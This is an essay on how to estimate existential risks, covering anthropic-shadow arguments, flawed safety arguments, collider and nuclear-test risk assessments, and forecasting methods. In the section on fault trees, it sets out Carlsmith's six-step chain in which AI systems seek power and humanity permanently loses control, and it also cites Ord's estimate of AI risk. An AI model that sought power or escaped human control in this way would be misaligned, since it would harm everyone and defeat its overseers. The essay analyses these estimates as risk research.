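For some catastrophes, Tegmark and Bostrom could look at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. If exotic particles had turned any planet from Mercury to Neptune into a black hole, its gravity would still pull on the other planets. Vacuum decay is harder to check because it would spread at the speed of light, so nobody would see it before it arrived. They instead used the date when the Earth formed. If vacuum decay were frequent, almost all civilisations would arise on planets that formed early, before their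 region was destroyed. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

They multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time t by e^(−t/τ), the chance that a region had survived until then, where τ is the average wait for a catastrophe. If τ were one billion years, a region would be about 55 times as likely to survive until five billion years after the Big Bang as until nine billion. They concluded with 95% confidence that the average wait is more than 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9% confidence that it is more than 1.1 billion.

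Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that most catastrophes can't strike a planet before it exists. An asteroid that crossed this part of space ten billion years ago did not stop the Earth from forming. If the danger begins only when the planet forms, a planet that forms late is as likely to produce observers as one that forms early, so its formation date provides no evidence about the risk. This is a good objection, but it doesn't apply to vacuum decay, which would have prevented new planets from forming. In their extended paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for finding loopholes in the first version and use the formation date only for vacuum decay. They also exclude disasters that become possible only with new technology, such as nuclear annihilation and engineered diseases.

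### How much the bias could matter for humanity

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested whether the same bias affected their own upper limit on extinction risk. People can't measure how long humanity has lasted until they have developed tools such as writing and science. If that always takes a long time, anyone able to ask the question will find that humanity has a long past, however high the risk was.

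They modelled the arrival of such observers in four ways. In the simplest, it depends on one lucky step that could happen in any year. Even if that step is extremely improbable, the bias only raises the ceiling from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. In a very dangerous world, a species would usually go extinct before the lucky step. The few that reached it would have done so unusually early and would look back on a short history, so a past of 200,000 years would still be surprising in such a world.

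The bias becomes severe only if observers take a long, nearly fixed time to develop, with almost no chance of developing early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible. People in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing was evidently not fixed.

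They also looked for signs that humanity had narrowly escaped extinction. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Indonesia, happened about 74,000 years ago, and according to one disputed theory it almost wiped out humanity. But people in South Africa thrived before and after it, and most great ape species show no sign of a population crash at the time. If humanity had survived Toba by luck, we would expect more great ape species to have suffered too.

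### Thomas's reply

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks no correction is needed. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) accepts the arithmetic behind the 5.5 and agrees that survivors tend to find fewer eruptions in their past than the true risk would produce. But it argues that the arithmetic leaves out the evidence that a long period of survival gives for a low risk, and that the two effects cancel exactly.

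In Thomas's main example, a supervolcano erupts before each generation with probability P, and people survive each eruption with probability Q. Jack belongs to a late generation. He knows Q and wants to estimate P, so he checks the geological record to find how often eruptions have happened. Thomas says Jack should expect P to be close to the frequency he finds, if the record is long enough.

Suppose Jack is in the eleventh generation, Q is 0.1, and the record contains one eruption. He is comparing the hypothesis that P is 1/2 with the hypothesis that P is 1/11.

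| Evidence | Chance if P is 1/2 | Chance if P is 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 generations | 0.14% | 39% |
| Exactly one eruption, given that none was fatal | 39% | 9.9% |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% |

The second row shows the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, one eruption in eleven generations is about four times as likely if P is 1/2 as if P is 1/11, the observed frequency. On its own, this row is evidence that the danger is 5.5 times what the record shows. But people would hardly ever survive eleven generations if P were 1/2, so the first row favours 1/11 by about 280 to 1. Together, the two rows favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1.

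This is the same as for a coin. If Jack flipped a coin eleven times and got one head, the result would also be 72 times as likely for a coin that lands heads one time in eleven as for a fair one. The algebra shows why. The chance of k eruptions in n generations, all of them survived, is proportional to

P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

The first two factors are the formula for coin flips. The deadliness of the eruptions appears only in Q^k, which doesn't contain P, so it can't affect the comparison between values of P.

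Thomas adds a dog to the coin example. The dog may bark each time the coin lands heads, but here it never does. Its silence suggests that there were few heads, but the owner has already counted them, so the silence doesn't change his estimate of the coin's bias. A fatal eruption in Jack's case corresponds to a bark.

The dog's owner would have survived a bark, but Jack would not have survived a fatal eruption. To argue that this difference doesn't matter, Thomas imagines Jill, who studies the Earth from the safety of Mars. She would exist whatever happened here, so the shadow can't affect her, and she can use the frequency of eruptions in the ordinary way. Jill and Jack could know all the same facts about the Earth's history. They would then differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, which Thomas argues has no bearing on how often volcanoes erupt.

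Comparing our survival to ordinary survivorship bias can mislead. If a researcher seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, their survival is little evidence for the diet, because he would have found some such people even if the diet did nothing. If he had instead picked ten young people at random who ate this diet, and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be strong evidence for it. Thomas argues that we can't just assume our own survival is like the first case.

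If he is right, the corrections in the other papers are unnecessary. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took the arrival of observers as given, but surviving long enough for observers to arrive is also evidence that the risk is low. If they included that evidence, their original ceilings would stand. Tegmark and Bostrom could have used the age of the universe, which would have raised their minimum average wait from 2.5 billion years to about 4.5 billion at 95% confidence.

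### What would bring the shadow back

Toby Crisford had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier in an online essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*. He found that the effect could return if there are many inhabited planets and we reason as though we were picked at random from observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Under this assumption, the fact that we are alive now is no evidence about the risk. Crisford thought this choice of group was arbitrary because it is unclear what the "same stage" would mean for aliens.

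He also gives a practical argument for learning from survival. In his example, you have two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, play Russian roulette with it and survive. Players who keep the same gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about once in 1,000. If you could learn nothing from surviving the first round, you would have no reason to prefer the same gun. One reader replied that Crisford should have considered only the histories that observers could see, but later withdrew the argument.

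Rose (2024), discussing Thomas's paper in an Effective Altruism Forum post also called *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, put the chance of eventually agreeing with Thomas entirely at over 80%. Lukas Finnveden objected in the comments that a small shadow reappears if there are at least two planets. In his example, people start out 50% confident that they live in a dangerous world and then survive one period. One way of reasoning about observers lowers this to 38.5%, and another lowers it to 35.7%. Survival is reassuring either way, and the two results differ by less than three percentage points. Trammell traced the gap to the doomsday argument, the much-disputed claim that humanity probably won't last long because otherwise we would be unusually early humans. Finnveden found this convincing, although he thought that an unusual choice of observers, like the one Crisford describes, could still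 produce a shadow.

Thomas admits that his reply depends on his principle that people who know the probability of an event should normally be that confident in it, even when the event affects how many people will ever exist. Some theories of how to reason about one's own existence conflict with this principle. His principle seems safer to rely on, because without it we could hardly learn a coin's bias if anyone's life depended on how it landed.

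The original warning is still right about one thing. If an event is possible but has never happened, its past frequency of zero underestimates its probability. *Anthropically blind* points out that this problem has nothing to do with death. It applies equally to the chance of heads on a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times in a row, and Laplace's rule handles both cases in the same way.

Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defends the shadow but expects that, even if it is strong, natural causes would leave the Earth habitable for millions of years. He worries that we may live on a planet where some catastrophe, mainly runaway global warming, is long overdue, so that a small human action could set it off, just as a pin bursts an over-inflated balloon. Thomas's reply makes it less likely that we have survived by luck on such a fragile planet. Human action could still set off a catastrophe,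 because a long record shows only that the Earth is stable under the conditions it has already been through.

### The missing record

For new technologies, selection bias is therefore much less of a problem than the lack of a relevant record. *Extinction of the human species* notes that extinction would require events that either were very improbable in the past or have no precedent.

For nuclear war, the shadow would change the estimated risk much less than ordinary statistical choices do. Suppose Thomas is wrong and the shadow is real, and that people would have a 90% chance of still being around to study the record after a nuclear war. The shadow could then raise the estimate by at most 11%, because it can't multiply the estimate by more than 1/Q, where Q is that 90% chance. Using Laplace's rule instead of the Jeffreys assumption doubles the estimate, and so does including 1945.

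For an engineered disease or an AI system that could kill everyone, the anthropic shadow could in theory bias risk estimates without limit. But the bias makes little difference when a technology has existed for only five years, because that record is too short to rule out even a 30% annual risk, whether or not it is biased. So even if Thomas is right that we can take the record at face value, we learn almost nothing from it.

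Waiting for a longer record is unrealistic. Even at the weaker 10% standard, lowering the ceiling on annual risk to 0.1% would take about 2,300 years of using the technology without a catastrophe, and the technology would have to stay much the same throughout. Anyone who needs an estimate sooner has to rely mostly on theory, experiments and expert judgement.

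## When the risk assessment itself may be wrong

Scientists can calculate a risk from theory when there is no useful record of past events. But a report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion is only as reliable as its argument, and experts make mistakes in far more than one in a billion arguments. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives a formula that takes such mistakes into account.

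### The formula

Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. The report gives P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X), which also depends on what might happen if the argument is flawed:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so you put the chance of a serious flaw at 1 in 1,000. You think a catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument were flawed, and put that chance at 1 in 1,000 too. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

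The same two guesses have very different effects on other reported risks.

| Reported risk | Risk after allowing for a flaw | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9.99% | Almost none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500,000 | Doubles |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million | About 1,000 times higher |
| Impossible | 1 in a million | No longer zero |

This is why ordinary risk managers can usually ignore the problem. Adding one in a million to a hazard's probability would rarely move it to a different band on the British risk matrix, and nobody would commission a study over that much extra chance of a house fire. But the same increase in the chance of a billion deaths adds 1,000 deaths to the expected loss.

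### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues use retracted papers as a rough guide to how often arguments fail. In 2007 Cokol and colleagues estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. This is weak evidence about a physics report. Such a report may get more checking than an ordinary paper, but many flawed papers are never retracted.

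Risk analysts usually distinguish uncertainty about the numbers in a model from uncertainty about which model to use. Neither category covers an arithmetic error or a mistake in the accepted background science. Ord and colleagues therefore divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To predict an asteroid's path, an astronomer might use Newton's laws as the theory. The model specifies which planets to include and where they are, and the calculations give a probability of impact. If each part had a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the whole argument would have about a 3-in-1,000 chance of failing.

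Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. Hospital studies suggest that about 1–2% of drug doses are wrong. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. Errors in computer code can also stay hidden until conditions become extreme. Programmers used a standard search routine in Java for nine years before anyone found that it failed on very large lists.

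The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 shows how a model can fail. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, its designers at Los Alamos predicted an explosion of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8, but the actual explosion was 15 megatons. (Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7.) Most of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-7, which the designers had expected to do almost nothing. Instead, fast neutrons split it and produced tritium, a powerful fusion fuel. The designers knew the relevant physics but had left this reaction out of their model. Fallout reached inhabited islands, and *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) puts the number of residents overexposed to radiation at about 665. One member of a Japanese fishing crew died.

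Bravo was one of six tests in the series, and the designers had made forecasts for five of the devices before it exploded.

| Test | Original forecast (megatons) | Forecast after Bravo | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 6 (range 4–8) | – | 15 |
| Romeo | 4 (1.5–7) | 8 (1.5–15) | 11 |
| Koon | 1 (0.33–2.5) | 1.5 (0.33–4) | 0.11 |
| Union | 3–4 (1–6) | 5–10 (1–18) | 6.9 |
| Nectar | 1.8 (1–2.5) | 2–3 (1–5) | 1.69 |

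Four of the five original ranges did not include the result. Large errors are understandable for new designs, but the ranges were supposed to allow for them. Because the designers had survived Bravo, they could revise the ranges, and only Koon fell outside the revised ones.

Ord and colleagues illustrate a failure of theory with the physicist Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. In the nineteenth century, he calculated that the planet had taken 20 to 40 million years to cool. Its true age is about 4.5 billion years. Kelvin could not have allowed for the heat from radioactive decay, because nobody had discovered radioactivity. However, geophysicists now think his bigger mistake was to assume that heat moves through the Earth's interior as it would through solid rock. His former assistant John Perry pointed this out in 1895, before radioactivity was discovered. By Ord and colleagues'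 own definitions, that would make Kelvin's case largely a failure of the model, so it can evidently be hard to tell which part of an argument failed, even a century later.

### Calculating whether the air would burn

The physicists who calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere did not know how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, because nobody had measured it. In their 1946 report, which Los Alamos National Laboratory later released, they therefore chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger wherever they lacked knowledge. For example, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react. They still found a margin of safety, though it became uncomfortably small at extreme temperatures.

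Pessimistic assumptions like these protect against wrong numbers. They help less if the reaction spreads in a way the model leaves out. The report mentions a "distant" possibility of this, in which some less simple kind of burning might keep itself going.

The report gives no probability of catastrophe, but Arthur Compton apparently had one. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed him for a magazine article in 1959, reported that he would have stopped the test if the chance of disaster had been greater than about three in a million. Calculation had supposedly put it slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, says it is hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced such a figure. When Kent asked Hans Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it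 was "far, far too large".

Bethe and Compton may have been answering different questions. Bethe thought the conditions for ignition could not arise, so for him P(X|A) was zero. Someone who trusted the physicists but thought they had a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and a 3-in-1,000 chance of disaster if they were, would get Compton's three in a million. There is no evidence that Compton reasoned this way, and both probabilities in the calculation would still be guesses.

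Castle Bravo is a reason not to set the chance of error at zero. Eight years after the ignition report, designers at the same laboratory misjudged which nuclear reactions mattered. But they were trying to predict the size of an explosion accurately, while the ignition report deliberately assumed the worst, which left it more room for error.

### Strangelets at Brookhaven

The next big dispute concerned the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together. In 1999 some people worried that it might create a black hole. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts how the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to reassure them and accidentally started a new scare. He dismissed the black holes, then mentioned that the collider might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter containing particles called strange quarks. In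 the worst case, a strangelet would convert every nucleus it met into more strange matter until it had consumed the Earth. Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible".

He and three colleagues then reviewed the dangers in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues). They found that a strange-matter disaster would require four things. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make these lumps, and they would have to carry a negative charge, because ordinary nuclei would repel positive ones. The review gave reasons to think each of these unlikely.

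It also used evidence from the Moon. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some of them are heavy nuclei like those in a collider. They have caused about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface without destroying it. But this is reassuring only if those collisions resemble the ones at RHIC. If strangelets came only from gold nuclei and always emerged at rest relative to the collision, the Moon's survival would not show that RHIC was safe.

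Arnon Dar and two colleagues avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any dangerous strangelets from these collisions would eventually have ended up in stars and destroyed them in explosions resembling supernovas. Dar and his colleagues used the number of supernovas astronomers see to calculate that the risk from RHIC was below 2 in a billion per year. This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet that lasted slightly longer than a ten-millionth of a second could be dangerous on Earth but would decay long before it reached a star. Kent (2000) notes in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* that such gaps do not weaken the theoretical case against strangelets.

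Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in Dar's argument. If each had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the reported risk. They also call the original RHIC argument flawed because it ignored that only survivors can examine the record, and they cite Tegmark and Bostrom's correction for this. If Thomas is right that no such correction is needed, the correction was mistaken and the RHIC argument was not flawed on this point.

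### An upper bound is not an estimate

Dar's figure is an upper bound, like the one on the risk of natural extinction inferred from 200,000 years of human survival. Kent stresses that such a bound gives no information about how far below it the actual risk lies. The actual risk could be zero, and will be if current physics is right. But anyone who relies on the bound alone has to ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were as high as the bound allows.

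By this test, the early reassurances were badly wrong. Dar and colleagues wrote that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. At a risk of 2 in a billion per year, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be about 63%. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 over the collider's ten-year life as "a comfortable margin of error".

Kent suggests how the reviewers might have gone wrong. On their assumptions, if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon would almost certainly have been destroyed. But if RHIC had a 1-in-10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, we would expect only about one dangerous strangelet on the Moon. The chance of getting none would be about 37%, so the Moon's survival is hardly evidence against a risk of that size.

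After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed these remarks and stopped trying to say what bound would be acceptable. They had always relied mainly on the theoretical arguments, and now said so more clearly. But Kent understood that the US government had approved the experiment based partly on the first version, and found that Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in 2003.

Kent also converted the bounds into expected deaths, using a world population of six billion. Dar's main bound allows up to 120 deaths over ten years, and the most cautious one in the revised Brookhaven review allows up to 60,000. RHIC would never have won approval if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rújula, one of Dar's co-authors, told New Scientist that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. The multiplication is legitimate if the result is treated as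 an upper limit rather than as the number of deaths physicists expected.

Kent compares the bounds with British rules for nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. An equally strict rule for human extinction, even without counting future generations, would keep the risk below about 1 in 10^15 per year. Critics replied that this ignores the benefits of the research, and Kent partly accepts this criticism. Under Ord and colleagues' formula, a safety argument with a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed can meet Kent's standard only if the yearly chance of catastrophe given a flaw is below one in a trillion.

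### Several arguments for the same conclusion

The chance of error never reaches zero, but more arguments can reduce it. If two independent arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, both will be flawed only once in a million cases. As with the reactor's backup generators, multiplying the chances gives too low a figure if both arguments can fail for the same reason. If a flaw in one argument meant a 10% chance of a flaw in the other, both would be flawed once in 10,000 cases.

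The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at the European laboratory CERN shows why a second argument is useful. In 1999 Wilczek argued that no existing type of accelerator could make a black hole. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that later work in string theory undermined his assumptions. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC might make black holes if space has extra dimensions. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), CERN's 2003 safety report then relied on Hawking radiation, a process by which tiny black holes should evaporate almost at once. Physicists widely accept the theory, but nobody had observed the radiation, so in 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano asked what would happen if black holes did not evaporate.

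In CERN's updated report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) estimate that cosmic rays hitting the Earth have already produced the equivalent of 100,000 LHC programmes of collisions. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might pass straight through the planet, while one made in a collider could be slow enough to stay.

A fast black hole with an electric charge would still slow down and stop inside the Earth. So for the LHC to be dangerous when cosmic rays are not, black holes would have to lose their charge without evaporating. Ellis and colleagues point out that the two processes depend on very similar physics. If physicists are wrong about evaporation, they are probably wrong about the loss of charge as well. A shared error would help in this rare case, because black holes made by cosmic rays would keep their charge and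 stop inside the Earth, and the Earth's survival would then be evidence that the LHC is safe.

The last argument covers black holes that are both stable and neutral. In some theories they would grow so slowly that the Earth would last for billions of years. In others they would grow quickly. Cosmic rays would also have made these black holes inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral ones. The fast-growing black holes would have destroyed those stars long ago, but astronomers can still see the stars.

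Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers cases where the previous one fails. The history supports them, since the other arguments still held after the original one lost its basis. A sceptic could reply that the reasons kept changing while the conclusion stayed the same, and that four of the 2008 report's five authors worked at CERN. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to help judge it, and to agree beforehand on how much risk was acceptable. Kent also warned that evidence from the Moon and stars isn't fully independent of theory, because physicists need theory to interpret it.

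Ord and colleagues recommend having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. They also suggest testing a method on smaller and more common accidents, which is possible with nuclear power. The American study of 1975 implied about one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. The world's reactors have run for very roughly that long since then, and at least five have melted down. The comparison is crude because the study covered only American designs, but it lets engineers check the method against real accidents. Collider risk assessments can't be tested this way because no collider has ever had a small strangelet accident.

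### Objections to the method

Mistakes can also make a danger look worse than it is. The Koon test, for example, produced only about a ninth of the predicted explosion. Ord and colleagues agree that error can push an estimate either way. But when the reported risk is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher. In the table above, by contrast, a reported risk of 1 in 10 drops very slightly. The argument about very small risks is less convincing when the reported figure is a deliberately pessimistic upper bound, because the best estimate may already be far below it.

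The method might also seem to forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way it could, and that keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. This reply works for pencils but is harder to apply to colliders, because somebody has described how one might destroy the Earth. Kent notes that research could also lead to a discovery that saves many lives, but it's unclear how much of the risk this would cancel.

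The argument also applies to itself, since Ord and colleagues may have made a mistake. (They did make a small one, calling the lost spacecraft the Mars Climate "Observer".) They suppose that there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and that we should take the reported one in a billion at face value. The remaining 10% chance that the risk is really one in a million still gives

0.9 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000,000

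or about one in 10 million, which is 100 times the reported risk. Serious doubt about the method therefore reduces the correction without removing it.

### The number nobody knows

Retractions and past mistakes give some idea of how often arguments are flawed. It is much harder to estimate P(X|not A), the probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what value to give it, and the result depends heavily on that value. Here the reported risk is again one in a billion and the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000.

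| P(X\|not A) | Overall risk | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | About 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million | 16 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 8 |

Ord and colleagues applied this reasoning to the LHC. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The probability of catastrophe if the argument was flawed would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument, and concluded that the safety assessment should not end with the existing report.

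A physicist could answer that most flaws would not make a collider dangerous. Kent found misprints in the risk figures, for example, which count as errors but do not make a strangelet more likely. Even if the evidence from the Moon were worthless, a disaster would still require all four of the conditions in the Brookhaven review. If each had an independent 1-in-10 chance, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000, well below 0.15%. These numbers are invented too, and a single error in the theory of quarks could affect several of the conditions at once. But the example shows that 1 in 1,000 is not a neutral starting point.

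RHIC began colliding gold nuclei in 2000 and the LHC began colliding protons in 2009, and neither has destroyed the Earth. We would expect this whether the original risk was zero, one in a billion or even one in a thousand, so we can't use it to judge who was right about the safety reports.

P(X|not A) also depends on the kind of danger. If the arguments against strangelets failed, it would still be doubtful that strangelets exist. But deadly viruses certainly exist and can spread from person to person, so if a laboratory claimed that an engineered virus had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a pandemic, a flaw in its argument would be much more worrying than a flaw in CERN's.

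## Estimating probabilities without precedents

The physicists who assessed the risks of particle colliders had a detailed theory. For most existential risks, researchers have neither such a theory nor a useful record of past cases, but they still publish probabilities. Their estimates for a single risk can differ by a factor of thousands.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed the existing methods for rigour, treatment of uncertainty, ease of use for researchers with few resources, and usefulness to policymakers. They found that no method was best for every purpose, and complained that researchers keep citing figures from badly applied methods when better versions exist. In *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Beard and Hobson (2024) draw the lesson that researchers need more varied methods and need to apply them more openly and rigorously.

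### From asteroid orbits to expert opinion

A model of the mechanism needs a well-tested theory and good measurements. Asteroids meet these requirements best. Based on the long-run average, the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres across will hit the Earth in a given century is about 1 in 6,000. But astronomers have tracked about 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre across and found none on course to hit us in the next hundred years. The remaining risk comes from the untracked 5%, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 120,000.

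Models of nuclear winter also use established physics, but researchers dispute how much soot burning cities would send into the upper atmosphere. Xia and colleagues' estimate of five billion deaths from famine depends on the amount being huge. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos modelled the fires after a smaller, regional war and found that much less soot would get that high, so the cooling would be milder.

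Extrapolation needs a record of smaller or similar events, and even a long record can leave a wide range of estimates. One analysis of the geological evidence suggests that an eruption as large as Toba happens between once every 60,000 years and once every six million years. The chance per century is then between 1 in 600 and 1 in 60,000. These figures cover only the eruption itself, and volcanologists doubt that an eruption of this size could kill everybody.

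Fault trees and similar chains of events need a probability for each step. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used such a chain to estimate the risk that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070.

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and acts strategically in the world | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% |
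| Some systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity has lost power for good | 40% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. This result is sensitive to small errors in the same direction, because they compound. Making every step ten percentage points less likely lowers it to 1.6%, and making every step ten points more likely (with the last capped at 100%) raises it to nearly 13%. Carlsmith had to estimate each step by judgment, whereas an engineer can count how often generators fail to start. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A chain like this also leaves out other routes to the same disaster.

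Asking individuals to estimate a probability takes little effort, but their answers can easily be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5%. When the researchers instead asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events for comparison, the median was about 1 in 15 million. Specialists may be steadier, but wording affects them too. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a similarly bad outcome from AI, depending on the question.

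Structured elicitation tries to correct some of these faults. In the Delphi method, experts give estimates anonymously, see what the others said and why, and then revise their own. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that tests experts on questions whose answers the analyst already knows and gives more weight to those who do well. Scientists have used it to advise on the volcano at Montserrat, where they could test experts on closely related questions. Test questions that measure the right kind of expertise are much harder to find for a future technology.

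### Three estimates of one danger

In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie showed how much the choice of method can matter by estimating the annual risk of human extinction from biotechnology in three ways.

| Method | Main inputs | Annual risk |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Opinions collected at a 2008 conference in Oxford | Up to 1 in 5,000 |
| Extrapolation | Deaths in past attacks, and a guess at how often the very worst would lead to extinction | About 1 in 700,000 |
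| Chain of events | Estimated rates of laboratory accidents, and a guess that 1 in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would kill everyone | Between 1 in 1.25 million and 1 in 60 million |

The highest figure is more than 10,000 times the lowest. Some of the difference is justified, because a laboratory accident is only one way biotechnology could cause a disaster. But both lower estimates depend on a guess about how often a huge biological disaster would lead to extinction. Researchers can't get that number from any record, and changing it tenfold changes each estimate tenfold.

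The survey also relies on guesses, but they are less visible because its participants made them in private. The participants had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophic risks, so they may have been more worried than other experts. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, who ran the survey, warned readers not to take it too seriously. Its median estimate of a 19% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes has nevertheless become one of the most quoted figures in the field.

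### Ord's estimates

The best-known estimates come from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). They cover existential catastrophes in the next hundred years, including permanent collapse as well as extinction. The last column gives the main kind of evidence available for each hazard.

| Hazard | Ord's estimate | Evidence available |
|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in a billion | Astronomical observations |
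| Asteroid or comet | 1 in a million | Measured orbits and past impacts |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | Geological record |
| Natural pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | Records of past epidemics |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Crises, near misses and disputed climate models |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Good physics, but little on how societies would respond to extreme warming |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Ecological studies that outline no direct path to extinction |
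| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Past weapons programmes, laboratory accidents and judgement |
| AI that does not share human values | 1 in 10 | Theoretical argument and surveys |
| Other risks from human activity, known and unforeseen | 1 in 50 and 1 in 30 | Judgement |
| All causes | 1 in 6 | |

Ord says the figures are the right order of magnitude, but that each could easily be too high or too low by a factor of three. In an interview, he explained the AI figure as combining roughly a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century with a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. The first number follows surveys of AI researchers, and the second is his own judgement.

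Nearly all of Ord's estimate of total existential risk comes from the hazards with the weakest evidence. He puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000, which can be checked against the long record of human survival. His estimate for human activities is over a thousand times higher, and no comparable check exists. We would expect this pattern if new technologies are the main danger, since humans would probably not have survived this long if an older hazard were as dangerous. But we would also expect it if researchers gave higher numbers wherever they had no evidence to check them against.

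David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has argued that Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach almost everyone, including people on remote islands, and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. Ord's 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics over a century works out at about 1 in 3,000 a year, far above both estimates that Millett and Snyder-Beattie built from accidents and attacks. Ord's figure also covers collapses that some people survive, but those would have to account for a very large difference between the estimates.

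Estimating each hazard separately can also understate the risk. A nuclear war might leave survivors unable to stop a pandemic that they could otherwise have stopped. The table has no row for such combinations, and their probability is even harder to estimate.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which tried to improve on individual guesses by having participants argue with each other. The 169 participants included 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease, climate or existential risk in general.

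Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers next merged these teams into mixed ones, and finally showed each team another team's forecasts and arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage.

Since a prize for correctly predicting extinction would be worthless, the organisers rewarded people for accuracy on short-run questions, for persuasive explanations, and for predicting what other participants would say about the long run. The last reward encourages people to think carefully about others' reasons, but it can't reveal an error that everyone shares.

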